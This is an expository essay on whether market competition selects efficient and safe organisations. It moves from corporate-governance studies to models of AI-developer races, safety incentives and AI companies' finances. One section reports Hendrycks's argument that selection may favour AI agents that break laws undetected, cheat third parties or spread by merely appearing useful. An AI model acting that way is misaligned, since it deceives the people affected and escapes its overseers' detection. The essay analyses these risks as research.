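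Klaus Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, argued that competition can make managers work harder because they fear bankruptcy, but can also reduce profits so that owners gain less from paying for that effort. Suppose careful management saves a bakery 10p a loaf, and the manager wants an extra £40 a day to provide it. If the bakery sells 1,000 loaves a day, the owner should pay her, because it saves £100. If new rivals cut sales to 300 loaves, it saves only £30, so the owner won't pay. But if the bakery is now likely to close unless it saves money, the manager may accept £20 to keep her job, and the owner should pay her. In one of Schmidt's examples, effort rises when the first few competitors enter a monopolist's market but falls when there are many.

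### State laws against takeovers

Researchers can't learn much by simply comparing well-governed firms with badly governed ones, because firms choose their own governance. A company that is already struggling may adopt takeover defences because it expects a bid, and the defences will look like the cause of its troubles. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, trace the problem to Alchian, whom they credit with the view that the economic environment tends to select the governance and other features that minimise total production costs. That view is closer to Fama and Jensen's than to Alchian's, but the problem exists on either view.

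In the 1980s and early 1990s, many American states passed business combination laws, under which a bidder who has bought a large stake in a company must typically wait three to five years before merging with it or selling its main assets. A company comes under the law of the state where it is incorporated, which is often not where it operates, so researchers can compare companies that gained protection from takeovers with similar companies that did not. Suppose profits fall from 12 to 10 per cent of assets at companies incorporated in Massachusetts, which passed its law in July 1989, and from 12 to 11 per cent at companies incorporated in states without such a law. The researcher would attribute the extra one-point fall to the law.

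Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) used this method in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*. After the laws passed, protected companies paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. The title alludes to John Hicks's 1935 remark that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life".

Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller then asked whether managers can enjoy the quiet life only when their firms face little competition. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010), they divided companies by how competitive their industries were. After the anti-takeover laws were passed, performance dropped significantly in non-competitive industries and hardly changed in competitive ones. An early abstract presents this as support for an "Alchian-Friedman-Stigler hypothesis" that managers in competitive industries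 must maximise their firms' value because the firms will not survive otherwise. Giroud and Mueller elsewhere describe this as an extreme view based on survivorship.

Alchian did not hold this view, since he thought any positive profit was enough for a firm to survive. The result also doesn't show that competition removed any firms. If managers in competitive industries kept working hard because they feared closure, researchers would see the same pattern without any firm closing. They might also see it if some managers became lax and their firms closed, because closed firms drop out of the later data.

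### Weak governance without a penalty

Giroud and Mueller (2011), in *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices*, examined companies' own rules instead of state laws. They used an index by Paul Gompers and two co-authors that counts how many of 24 provisions limiting shareholders' power apply to each company. To measure competition, they added up the squares of firms' market shares in each industry, which gives 0.25 for four equal firms and 0.01 for a hundred.

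Gompers and his co-authors found that in the 1990s an investor who bought companies with 5 or fewer provisions, and bet against those with 14 or more, would have earned 0.67 per cent a month after adjusting for risk. In a 2008 draft, Giroud and Mueller reported that the gain was small and statistically insignificant in the most competitive third of industries, but 1.47 per cent a month in the least competitive third. When they extended the data to 2006, the average gain across all industries was no longer statistically significant, but the gain in the least competitive third was still 0.99 per cent a month.

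A gain of 1.47 per cent a month compounds to about 19 per cent a year. This doesn't measure how much value bad governance wasted each year, because share returns reflect surprises. If investors already expect a company to waste money, its share price will be low, and anyone who buys at that price can still earn a normal return. Giroud and Mueller found some evidence that analysts were surprised. They had underestimated the earnings advantage of well-governed companies in non-competitive industries, though perhaps not by enough to explain the whole gain.

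The evidence on company value and costs is easier to interpret. In the least competitive third of industries, better-governed companies had significantly higher market values relative to their assets in 16 of the 17 years from 1990 to 2006. In the most competitive third, the difference was never significant. In the published article, weakly governed companies also had lower labour productivity and higher input costs and made worse acquisitions, but only in non-competitive industries. These results suggest that a monopolist's owners are less successful than others at preventing waste, though they may well have as much reason to prevent it, as Jensen and Meckling had argued.

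If competition removed badly governed companies, such companies should be rarer in competitive industries. Giroud and Mueller report in a draft that a company's governance score has almost no correlation with the concentration of its industry. Chou, Ng and colleagues (2011) even found in *Product market competition and corporate governance* that firms in competitive industries tend to have weaker governance. So competition seems to reduce the harm from weak governance without making it less common.

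Fama and Jensen could accept this. If customers already punish waste, shareholders gain little from paying for extra supervision, so the cheapest form of organisation in a competitive industry may be one with few controls. Such firms would then not be badly governed. In a later review, Karpoff and Wittry similarly conclude that takeover defences have benefits and drawbacks that vary between firms and over a firm's life. For example, a young company with a ten-year project may need protection from bidders who see only its current losses.

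### Did the laws protect anybody?

The state laws are a less clean experiment than they first appeared. Karpoff and Wittry point out that 38 states had passed an earlier set of takeover laws, which gave managers very strong protection until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in June 1982. Massachusetts had such a law from May 1976. A study that starts in 1976 and treats Massachusetts companies as weakly protected until 1989 is therefore wrong about nearly half of those years.

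The effect of any one law is also hard to isolate. After 1982, 43 states passed at least 153 new takeover laws of five main types, and many companies had their own takeover defences. Twenty-five companies had lobbied for the business combination laws that covered them, so those laws were hardly outside events for them.

Karpoff and Wittry first repeated the usual test and found that business combination laws reduced companies' return on assets by 1.7 percentage points. Once they accounted for other laws, court rulings and lobbying, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Among 2,045 companies with their own takeover defences, the laws had no significant effect on any of the seven outcomes examined, including investment and debt. They also simulated data in which the laws had no effect, and showed that the usual tests could still find one. In the published version,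 *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), they argue that this context has a major effect on the results.

In their full analysis, companies covered by some of the other takeover laws had lower returns. Bertrand and Mullainathan may therefore have been right that managers protected from takeovers become lax, but have misidentified the law that protected them.

Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, is more sceptical. His main reason is the poison pill, a defence that lets a company issue rights to every shareholder except the bidder, which makes a takeover ruinously expensive. A board can usually adopt one within a day, and Delaware's highest court approved the practice in 1985. Legal scholars therefore say that even a company without a pill has a "shadow pill", and that antitakeover laws add almost nothing to its protection.

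Baker also found a problem with the statistical method. New York passed its business combination law in 1985, so the usual method estimates the effect of the 1989 Massachusetts law partly by comparing Massachusetts companies with New York ones. If New York companies' profits were still falling by a point because of their own law when the Massachusetts law lowered profits there by a point, the comparison would show no effect, although both laws had reduced profits. In other cases, the estimated effect can have the wrong sign.

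When Baker stopped using companies already covered by a law as the comparison group, he found little evidence that business combination laws changed anything. For laws endorsing poison pills, he estimated effects on return on assets of −1.7, −0.7 and +0.3 percentage points, depending on which other factors he controlled for. None differed significantly from zero, but the uncertainty range for the first was −4.4 to +1.1, so he could not rule out a large fall. He kept his sceptical conclusion in a November 2025 version, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*. *Shadow pills visible pill policy and firm value* (2026) still uses the laws endorsing poison pills as a natural experiment, on the grounds that they strengthened both actual and shadow pills.

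Baker's estimates are averages across all industries, so profits could still have fallen among companies with few competitors. But if business combination laws barely changed managers' protection from takeover, any fall in those industries must have had some other cause. Giroud and Mueller's 2010 result would then be little evidence of how competition disciplines managers. Their results on companies' own takeover defences don't depend on the laws, but are open to the original objection that companies choose those defences.

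In 1983 Fama and Jensen treated takeovers as an important safeguard for the shareholders of open corporations. Two years later the Delaware ruling on the poison pill made hostile bids much harder, but the open corporation survived. Either its other safeguards were good enough, or it survived with higher agency costs.

### Eldest sons

Takeover defences are an indirect sign of bad management, but researchers can also ask managers what they do. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) had interviewers telephone managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how it tracked output and dealt with employees who performed badly. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers did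 not know how well the firms were doing financially.

Firms with higher management scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Scores were also higher in more competitive markets, whether Bloom and Van Reenen measured competition by imports, industry profits or the number of rivals a firm reported. This is better evidence for selection than the takeover studies, because it links management directly to survival. However, a survey at one point in time can't show whether competitive markets have better managers because bad firms closed or because they improved.

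Family firms did badly if they had passed control to the eldest son, but not if they had hired an outsider to run the firm. Weak competition and inheritance by eldest sons together accounted for about half of the tail of very badly managed firms.

These firms fit Fama and Jensen's second hypothesis well, since the people who make the decisions also own the firm. Ownership gives the eldest son a reason to manage well, but it doesn't make him good at it. If a bakery could earn £100,000 a year and earns £40,000 under his management, the family forgoes £60,000 a year, which it may accept to keep the business. Nobody can buy the firm without the family's consent, and it can carry on until competition removes the remaining £40,000. Tax rules may also help it survive. Britain, for instance, then exempted many family businesses from inheritance tax, which made it cheaper to hand one down than to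 sell it and leave the money to the children.

### Jensen's second thoughts

Ten years after his work with Fama on survival, Jensen argued that boards had largely failed to control managers and that competition was too slow to make up for it. He made this argument in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (1993), his presidential address to the American Finance Association. New technology had left many industries with too many factories, and he thought managers were reluctant to close them. He still held that firms must supply what customers want at a competitive price to survive, but he warned that by the time customers force a change, it may be too late to save much of the company.

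Jensen's main example was General Motors. He calculated that the company spent more on research and net investment from 1980 to 1990 than it would have cost to buy all the shares of Toyota and Honda at their 1985 prices. The board dismissed the chief executive in 1992. Jensen considered this a failure because General Motors had been a high-cost producer for over a decade before the board acted, although many people saw the dismissal as proof that boards work. The company did not go bankrupt until 2009, and the American government then paid to keep it going, a case covered by Friedman's proviso about outside resources.

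Jensen had more confidence in takeovers, which act faster than customers do. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the 500 largest American industrial companies lost their independence in the 1980s, and that Jensen compared the takeover boom to an industrial revolution. He had also predicted that leveraged buyouts would replace companies with widely held shares. Ma and Shleifer note that this did not happen, although private equity, as such buyouts came to be called, grew into a large industry. Either companies with widely held shares have survived for more than thirty years despite having higher agency costs, or even Jensen, a founder of the theory, could not tell which form had lower costs.

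### Farmers, lawyers and investors as owners

Henry Hansmann (1996), in *The Ownership of Enterprise*, extended the theory to organisations whose owners are not investors. He called everyone who deals with a firm a patron, including its customers, workers, suppliers and lenders. Any group of patrons could own the firm, and the others would then deal with it by contract. He expected the surviving arrangement to be the one with the lowest total cost:

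total cost if group j owns the firm = Oⱼ + the sum of Cᵢ for all other groups.

Oⱼ is the cost of ownership to group j, including the costs of supervising managers, making decisions together and bearing risk. Cᵢ is the cost of dealing with group i by contract instead of making it the owner.

Suppose many farmers have to sell their milk to a single dairy. If investors own it, the farmers may fear low prices, haggle and produce less milk, at a cost of 12. Ownership costs the investors another 2, for a total of 14. If the farmers own the dairy, ownership costs them 5, mostly in meetings and supervision, and raising money from investors by contract costs 3, for a total of 8. If two more dairies open nearby and compete for milk, the farmers' cost of dealing with an investor-owned dairy may fall from 12 to 2, which would reduce the total under investor ownership to 4. So a cooperative may survive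 because it has the lowest costs when competition is weak, and lose that advantage when competition increases.

Hansmann emphasised how hard it is for owners to make decisions together. Investors mostly want the same thing, profit, while workers with different jobs may disagree about pay, hours and which factory to close. He therefore expected workers to own firms mainly where they do similar work, as partners in a law firm do. Fama and Jensen had instead emphasised that lawyers can judge one another's work and share liability for one another's mistakes. Hansmann objected that lawyers are unusually easy to monitor, since they record their hours and clients know who did the work. Law partnerships have remained common even though most American states now let firms limit partners' liability for colleagues' mistakes, which suggests that shared liability was not essential.

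Most American states also forbid non-lawyers to own law firms, so the survival of partnerships there is weak evidence about their cost. England is a better test because outside investors have been able to own law firms there for more than a decade. The leading English firms are still partnerships, which supports the view that the form suits legal work, though it doesn't show whether Hansmann or Fama and Jensen had the right explanation.

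### Danish companies without ordinary owners

Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk. Typically, a founder permanently gives a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners or members. The foundation's board members usually choose their own successors and cannot keep the profits for themselves. Fama and Jensen thought that nonprofits work because donors sit on their boards and could stop giving. A company controlled by a foundation doesn't need donations, and its founder may have died a century ago, so on their account it should have high agency costs.

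Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies. One explanation is that foundation ownership does provide adequate controls. Hansmann and Thomsen later studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies and found that they performed better where "managerial distance", roughly how separate a foundation is from its company's management, was greater. This supports Fama and Jensen's first hypothesis, that people who manage other people's money need somebody separate to control them, even though the foundation isn't a residual claimant in the ordinary sense.

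A foundation can also intervene forcefully. In 2025 Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other directors left after a disagreement with the controlling foundation, whose own chairman then also became chairman of the company. The foundation acted without waiting for a takeover or bankruptcy, but it reduced the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen had associated with good performance.

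Founders may also have given away companies that were already unusually strong, in which case equal performance afterwards could conceal a decline. To find out, a researcher would have to compare each company's performance before and after the gift with that of similar companies whose founders sold them or left them to their families.

Weak competition is a less convincing general explanation. Patents protect Novo Nordisk's medicines and well-known brands protect Carlsberg, but Maersk competes with other shipping lines worldwide. Weak competition also cannot explain why foundation-owned companies do about as well as other listed companies, unless foundation-owned companies face less competition.

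Foundation-owned companies may last mainly because they are financially cautious and have patient owners, rather than because they are efficient. Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that they borrow less, replace managers less often and survive longer than other companies. In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm that keeps large reserves can outlast one that maximises profit. A foundation has no heirs who want to spend the money, so it is the kind of patient owner that does well in Blume and Easley's model.

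Organisations without ordinary owners may survive simply because nobody has a reason to close them. In 2003 Hansmann, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that when demand for hospital care fell in America, for-profit hospitals cut capacity fastest and non-religious nonprofits slowest. Investors could take their money out of a for-profit hospital that was no longer worth running, but nonprofits had no investors who could do the same. A Danish foundation with a controlling stake might similarly keep a company going after ordinary shareholders would have sold it.

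Tax and law also help determine where the form exists. Danish law recognises foundations that run businesses and lets them deduct charitable grants from their taxable income. In 1969, the US Congress generally limited a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20 per cent of a company's voting shares. American foundations had to sell many of their controlling stakes, whether or not the companies were well run. Fama and Jensen's premise excludes cases where an authority dictates the form of organisation, so the rarity of foundation-controlled companies in America is not evidence that they have high costs.

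## Arguments and models on whether competition selects safe AI developers

If competition works as Fama and Jensen describe, it selects organisations with low private costs. Whether it also selects safe ones depends on who bears the cost of the harm they do. In the earlier example, workshops of form B survived because each unit cost them 93, against 95 in factories of form A. Suppose each unit from a workshop also does 10 of harm to outsiders, while the factories do none. The workshop's social cost is then 103 per unit, against the factory's 95, but the workshop still survives, as the dirty paper mill did.

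The outcome reverses if the workshops have to pay for enough of the harm. If they pay a fraction f of it, then

B's private cost = 93 + 10f,

which exceeds 95 when f is more than a fifth. The required fraction depends on how much B saves. If B's private cost were 83, it would survive even if it paid for all the harm, and it should, since its social cost would be only 93.

If A and B are companies that develop AI, A might spend three months on testing before a release while B skips it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts, explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many of the victims are also not the developer's customers, so they cannot punish it by cancelling a subscription. For example, somebody might use an AI system to make intimate images of a woman without her consent.

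### Who can make safety pay

The optimistic view is that several groups can penalise a dangerous developer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield 2019) describes how this works in other industries. Customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous, and the company that sells it may also lose its reputation, face lawsuits and provoke stricter regulation. Its staff may object too. If engineers would work for B only at wages that added 3 to the cost of each unit, B's unit cost would be 96 and A would survive. Insurers could also charge risky developers more, though a developer needs insurance only against harm it would otherwise have to pay for.

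These incentives work well only if the company knows how safe its product is, its customers can find out, and it expects to deal with customers and regulators for long enough to care what they think. Askell and colleagues doubted that AI developers meet these conditions. Even experts find it hard to predict when a neural network will fail, and regulators would need to understand a technology that changes quickly, made by companies that can move abroad. Courts may not help much with the largest accidents, because a company can't pay more than it has. A developer worth £10 billion that does £100 billion of damage pays at most a tenth of it. If B's harm came from accidents of that kind, B would expect to pay only 1 per unit, for a total of 94, and would still undercut A.

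Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces have made them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. This suggests that governments could change what competition among AI developers rewards. But a drug mostly harms the people who take it, and its maker can test it on a few thousand volunteers first. The harm from an AI system that could disable a power grid wouldn't fall mainly on its users, and its developer couldn't test it on a small group in the same way.

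Askell and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe it. They thought that other motives, such as wanting to benefit people, would usually make companies more careful. But selection arguments imply that if care costs a developer money it never recovers, the developer can act on those motives only as long as its owners can afford the loss.

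Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the optimistic view a formal model. One developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. More safety training makes such mistakes rarer, so an agency's cost per booking is

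c = a + b/n^β.

Here n is the amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how costly mistakes are, and β is how quickly mistakes become rarer as the data grows. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the cost of mistakes.

In this model, competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. Suppose that £1,000 of extra training saves an agency £800 in accidents, and that its lower costs also let it win £500 of profit from its rivals. The agency spends the £1,000 because it gains £1,300, although the agencies together gain only £800. The developer has weaker incentives and may invest too little, because it bears no accident costs and recovers only part of the value of its safety work through the fees it negotiates. In the model, minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict ones can reduce profits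 so much that the developer leaves the market.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful. The result is a good reason to expect companies to fix mistakes that embarrass them in front of customers, but a much weaker reason to expect the developer of the underlying model to guard against disasters.

### Ten years without a disaster

Customers, courts and insurers learn largely from what has already gone wrong, which is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. If a risky developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that ruins it, its probability of surviving ten years is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. A safe developer, with no such risk, is certain to avoid ruin of this kind. An observer who at first thinks a developer equally likely to be safe or risky should, after seeing it survive ten years, put the chance that it is safe at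 1/(1 + 0.90), or about 53 per cent. Raising this to 95 per cent would take nearly 300 years of survival.

Competition may reward the risky developer. Suppose skipping precautions lets a developer grow by 10 per cent a year instead of 8 per cent, but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything. After ten years, it has a nine in ten chance of being a fifth larger than its safe rival. Investors who spread their money over many risky developers would do well, because their growth would still average 8.9 per cent a year. They are right to take the risk if only they lose when a developer fails, but they have no financial reason to count the harm an accident does to other people.

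Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. If there were 100 risky developers instead, about ten would fail within a decade, and a researcher could look for what the failures had in common. And if one careless company's accident ruined all the companies, competition could not select the careful ones.

Near misses are more useful evidence. If reckless developers also have more small accidents, regulators and customers can compare developers long before a disaster. But a developer may fix the small failures that people notice without reducing the risk of a large one.

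### A race to be first

The arguments so far treat safety as a cost like any other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which safety also slows developers down and most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, and either succeeds, with probability s, or causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

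Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − D, and would then succeed with a probability of about s − D. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ D/e.

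So the leader chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3.

This figure depends heavily on enmity. If e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and if e is 0.2 or less, it takes every precaution. Two hostile governments might have an enmity close to 1. We should expect a lower value for a company, because a rival's success would usually mean losing customers, whereas a disaster of the kind in the model could kill its managers.

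Adding teams makes the race closer and disaster more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Ignorance reduces the risk, because a leader that doesn't know how close its rival is cannot cut its safety to match. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

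Every team would gain if all could commit to being safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, uses the fact that, before anyone knows which team is most capable, each team is equally likely to win. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's expected value is half the average safety level, which is about 0.17 in the race and 0.5 if both teams take every precaution.

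In this model, the most capable team always wins and competition only makes it less careful, so this isn't selection in Alchian's sense. Competition worked similarly in the concrete plants that Backus studied, where it changed how managers ran the plants instead of closing the worst ones. Selection would matter if safety levels were fixed habits. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and always chooses a safety level of 0.7, while another has a capability of 0.6 and always chooses 0.3. Their scores (capability minus safety level) are 0.1 and 0.3, so the less capable and more dangerous team wins.

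The model omits most of what the optimists rely on. It has no customers, courts or regulators, and more safety always means slower development. Armstrong and colleagues mention other simplifications, such as assuming that capabilities are known with certainty and that all teams are equally hostile to one another. The teams also choose only once, so none can slow down and wait to see whether a rival does the same. The model also leaves out harm to anyone outside the teams, an omission that favours the optimists.

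Being first may also be worth less than the model assumes. Askell and colleagues, who share the worry about a race, acknowledge that companies entering a market later can copy the leader's research and learn more about what customers want. They add that AI development may be a continuing contest to stay ahead, with no finishing line. In that case, a developer that loses the lead can regain it later, so it has less reason to take extreme risks for speed.

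### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies natural selection more to AI agents than to the companies that make them. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. They meet the conditions for selection because they differ, new versions resemble old ones and some spread more widely than others. He expects selection to favour "selfish" agents, those that spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second will sometimes do better. Companies that refuse to use such agents may lose business to those that do. Hendrycks compares this to markets in which companies succeed while polluting or treating their workers badly.

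These conditions make selection possible, but its direction depends on whether agents with a trait spread faster or slower than others, as it did for the firms in the wage example. For harmful traits, that again depends on who bears the harm and whether anyone can trace it. Hendrycks describes how people gave up the browser Internet Explorer because it was slow and often displayed pages incorrectly. They would also give up an agent that they caught cheating them. But if an agent cheats a user's suppliers and nobody finds out, the user profits and may buy more copies.

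Penrose's objection to Alchian also applies here. People decide which AI systems to train and sell, so a developer can deliberately favour honest ones. This works only if the developer can recognise honest systems, and Hendrycks warns that an agent may spread just by appearing useful.

Hendrycks's argument is strongest on the speed of selection. A slightly better bakery may need a century to dominate its rival, but a company can copy an AI agent in moments and replace it with a new version within months. Harmful traits could become common before courts or regulators respond. He accepts that coordination could prevent this, but thinks it would have to be on an unprecedented scale.

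### Disasters that ruin every developer

Several models from 2026 assume, like Armstrong and colleagues, that a disaster would hurt careful and careless developers alike. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, they all shift resources from safety to speed. Once the market is large enough, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

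Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. She said a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a firm that stays out faces a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost it 100, so its expected loss is 30. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 32 per cent, but if none happens the firm has a one in four chance of a prize worth 80. Its expected loss falls to 18.4, so it joins, although it would lose nothing if nobody raced. Competition cannot remove firms for joining, because those that stay out expect to lose even more.

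Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that rivals can sometimes avoid this outcome if they can watch each other. In their model, two firms decide when to stop developing a technology. Further development raises a firm's profits but may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival made no further progress. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent a month, the firm carries on. If the chance is 5 per cent, the firm would prefer to stop, as long as its rival stops too.

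The second case differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the prisoner's dilemma also doesn't fit competition between countries, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly models states that might pause out of self-interest, depending on factors such as the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control of AI. States have no customers and rarely go bankrupt, so these arguments apply only partly to companies.

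In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the two firms see each other stop immediately, they always stop before the risk outweighs the profits. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until a disaster occurs. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the teams in their model learn how capable a rival is but cannot respond to what it does next. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn that a rival has stopped and can then stop themselves.

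In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady speed. Suppose that a firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits by α a year and lowers its rival's by β, and that safety research advances at a fraction g of that speed. Two equally advanced firms that have just reached the limit of what is safe do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least

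(1 − g)(α − β).

If α is 12 per cent, β is 8 per cent and g is a half, the threshold is a risk of 2 per cent a year. The firms may still race when the risk is higher than this, because each will hold back only if it expects the other to, and hidden progress makes that harder to expect. If the risk is lower, they have no shared interest in slowing down. At 1.5 per cent a year, for example, both would earn more by racing, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be 14 per cent.

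Harm to people outside the firms matters most in this second case. In the model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster. If a disaster could also kill outsiders, the risk would still be too high even if the firms cooperated perfectly. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to hold back if they considered losses to society.

### How much the assumptions matter

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of a race comes from the prize and how much from shared risk. In the main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming for AI research to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint value would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

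A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss, so speed looks three times as attractive to each lab as it is to the labs jointly. With a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month and no prize for being first, a lab would accept another month of delay if it reduced the cumulative risk by more than 0.75 per cent. At the racing speed, another month would reduce it by 8.3 per cent. In the model, only the labs' wish to beat one another can explain why they still refuse to wait.

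However, Gan set the strength of this wish so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, and took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures therefore show how strongly labs would have to want the prize to take such risks. They are not evidence that real labs are taking them.

Gan's case for a common rule also requires delay to make AI safer, which it does in the model because safety researchers keep learning while development slows. If they learned nothing, going slower would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two countries and likewise assumes that both learn about safety at the same fixed rate, whatever they spend. If safety instead depends mainly on money and computing power, a developer with large profits might be safer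 than a poor one that moves slowly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find something similar when there are few firms, because extra resources then let each firm spend more on both safety and speed.

The models also differ on how much one careful developer can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's example, rivals slow down only partly, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. Publishing every discovery immediately would have the same effect as the common rule, because no lab could get ahead. This result describes an ideal case, since real labs would publish late or keep some discoveries secret.

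Even developers who bore the whole cost of their own accidents might take too many risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which describes the same game, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe choices also increased a player's risk of losing all their own winnings, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, but did not endanger the other player's. *Falling Behind* concludes that unsafe choices came partly from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. A short game is weak evidence about how a company's board behaves, but it gives some reason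 to doubt that liability alone would prevent excessive risk-taking.

Optimists and pessimists disagree largely because they consider different kinds of harm. In Tsoy's model, firms bear the losses from frequent mistakes that annoy their own customers, and can reduce those mistakes without making the product worse. In the race models, a developer that takes precautions loses the lead, and the harm is a rare disaster that falls on everyone. The same company can face both situations. Suppose it has £10 million to spend on safety. Making a chatbot less rude might bring in £15 million from customers, while preventing a catastrophe might save the company £2 million in expected losses and other people £200 million. A company that wants to outlast its rivals will choose the first, and its customers will see a safer product even though the risk of catastrophe has not been reduced.

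## How AI developers' governance and safety commitments have fared under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, adopted structures meant to stop investors from deciding how much safety to give up for profit. If such restraint reduces profits, a selection argument implies that both companies should fall behind rivals that do whatever is most profitable. But by November 2026 Anthropic's stock market value was about $1.3 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a similar valuation.

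The record so far is weak evidence that restraint helps a company compete. Few companies build the most capable models, and too few have closed to compare the governance of survivors and failures. Investors have also covered much of the cost of growth, and Friedman's claim about survival does not cover firms that depend on outside money.

### Who paid for the growth

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and its operating losses as $2.98 billion and $8.06 billion. Over the two years, customers therefore paid for less than a third of its operating costs.

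The position changed in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion and its operating loss $693 million, so customers covered about 96 per cent of operating costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. At the 2025 rate of loss, that would last 16 years. But Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and a fall in revenue could make those promises very hard to keep.

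Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and $26 billion more from a private sale. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and might list in 2027.

Investors, rather than customers, could select efficient developers by refusing money to badly run ones, but some investors have other reasons to invest. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), the buyers in the private sale included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which make or design chips. Suppose a chip maker invests £100 million in a developer, which spends it all on the investor's chips. If the chips cost £40 million to make, the chip maker loses nothing if its shares end up worth at least £40 million. It can therefore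 gain from keeping a customer in business even if the customer is a poor investment.

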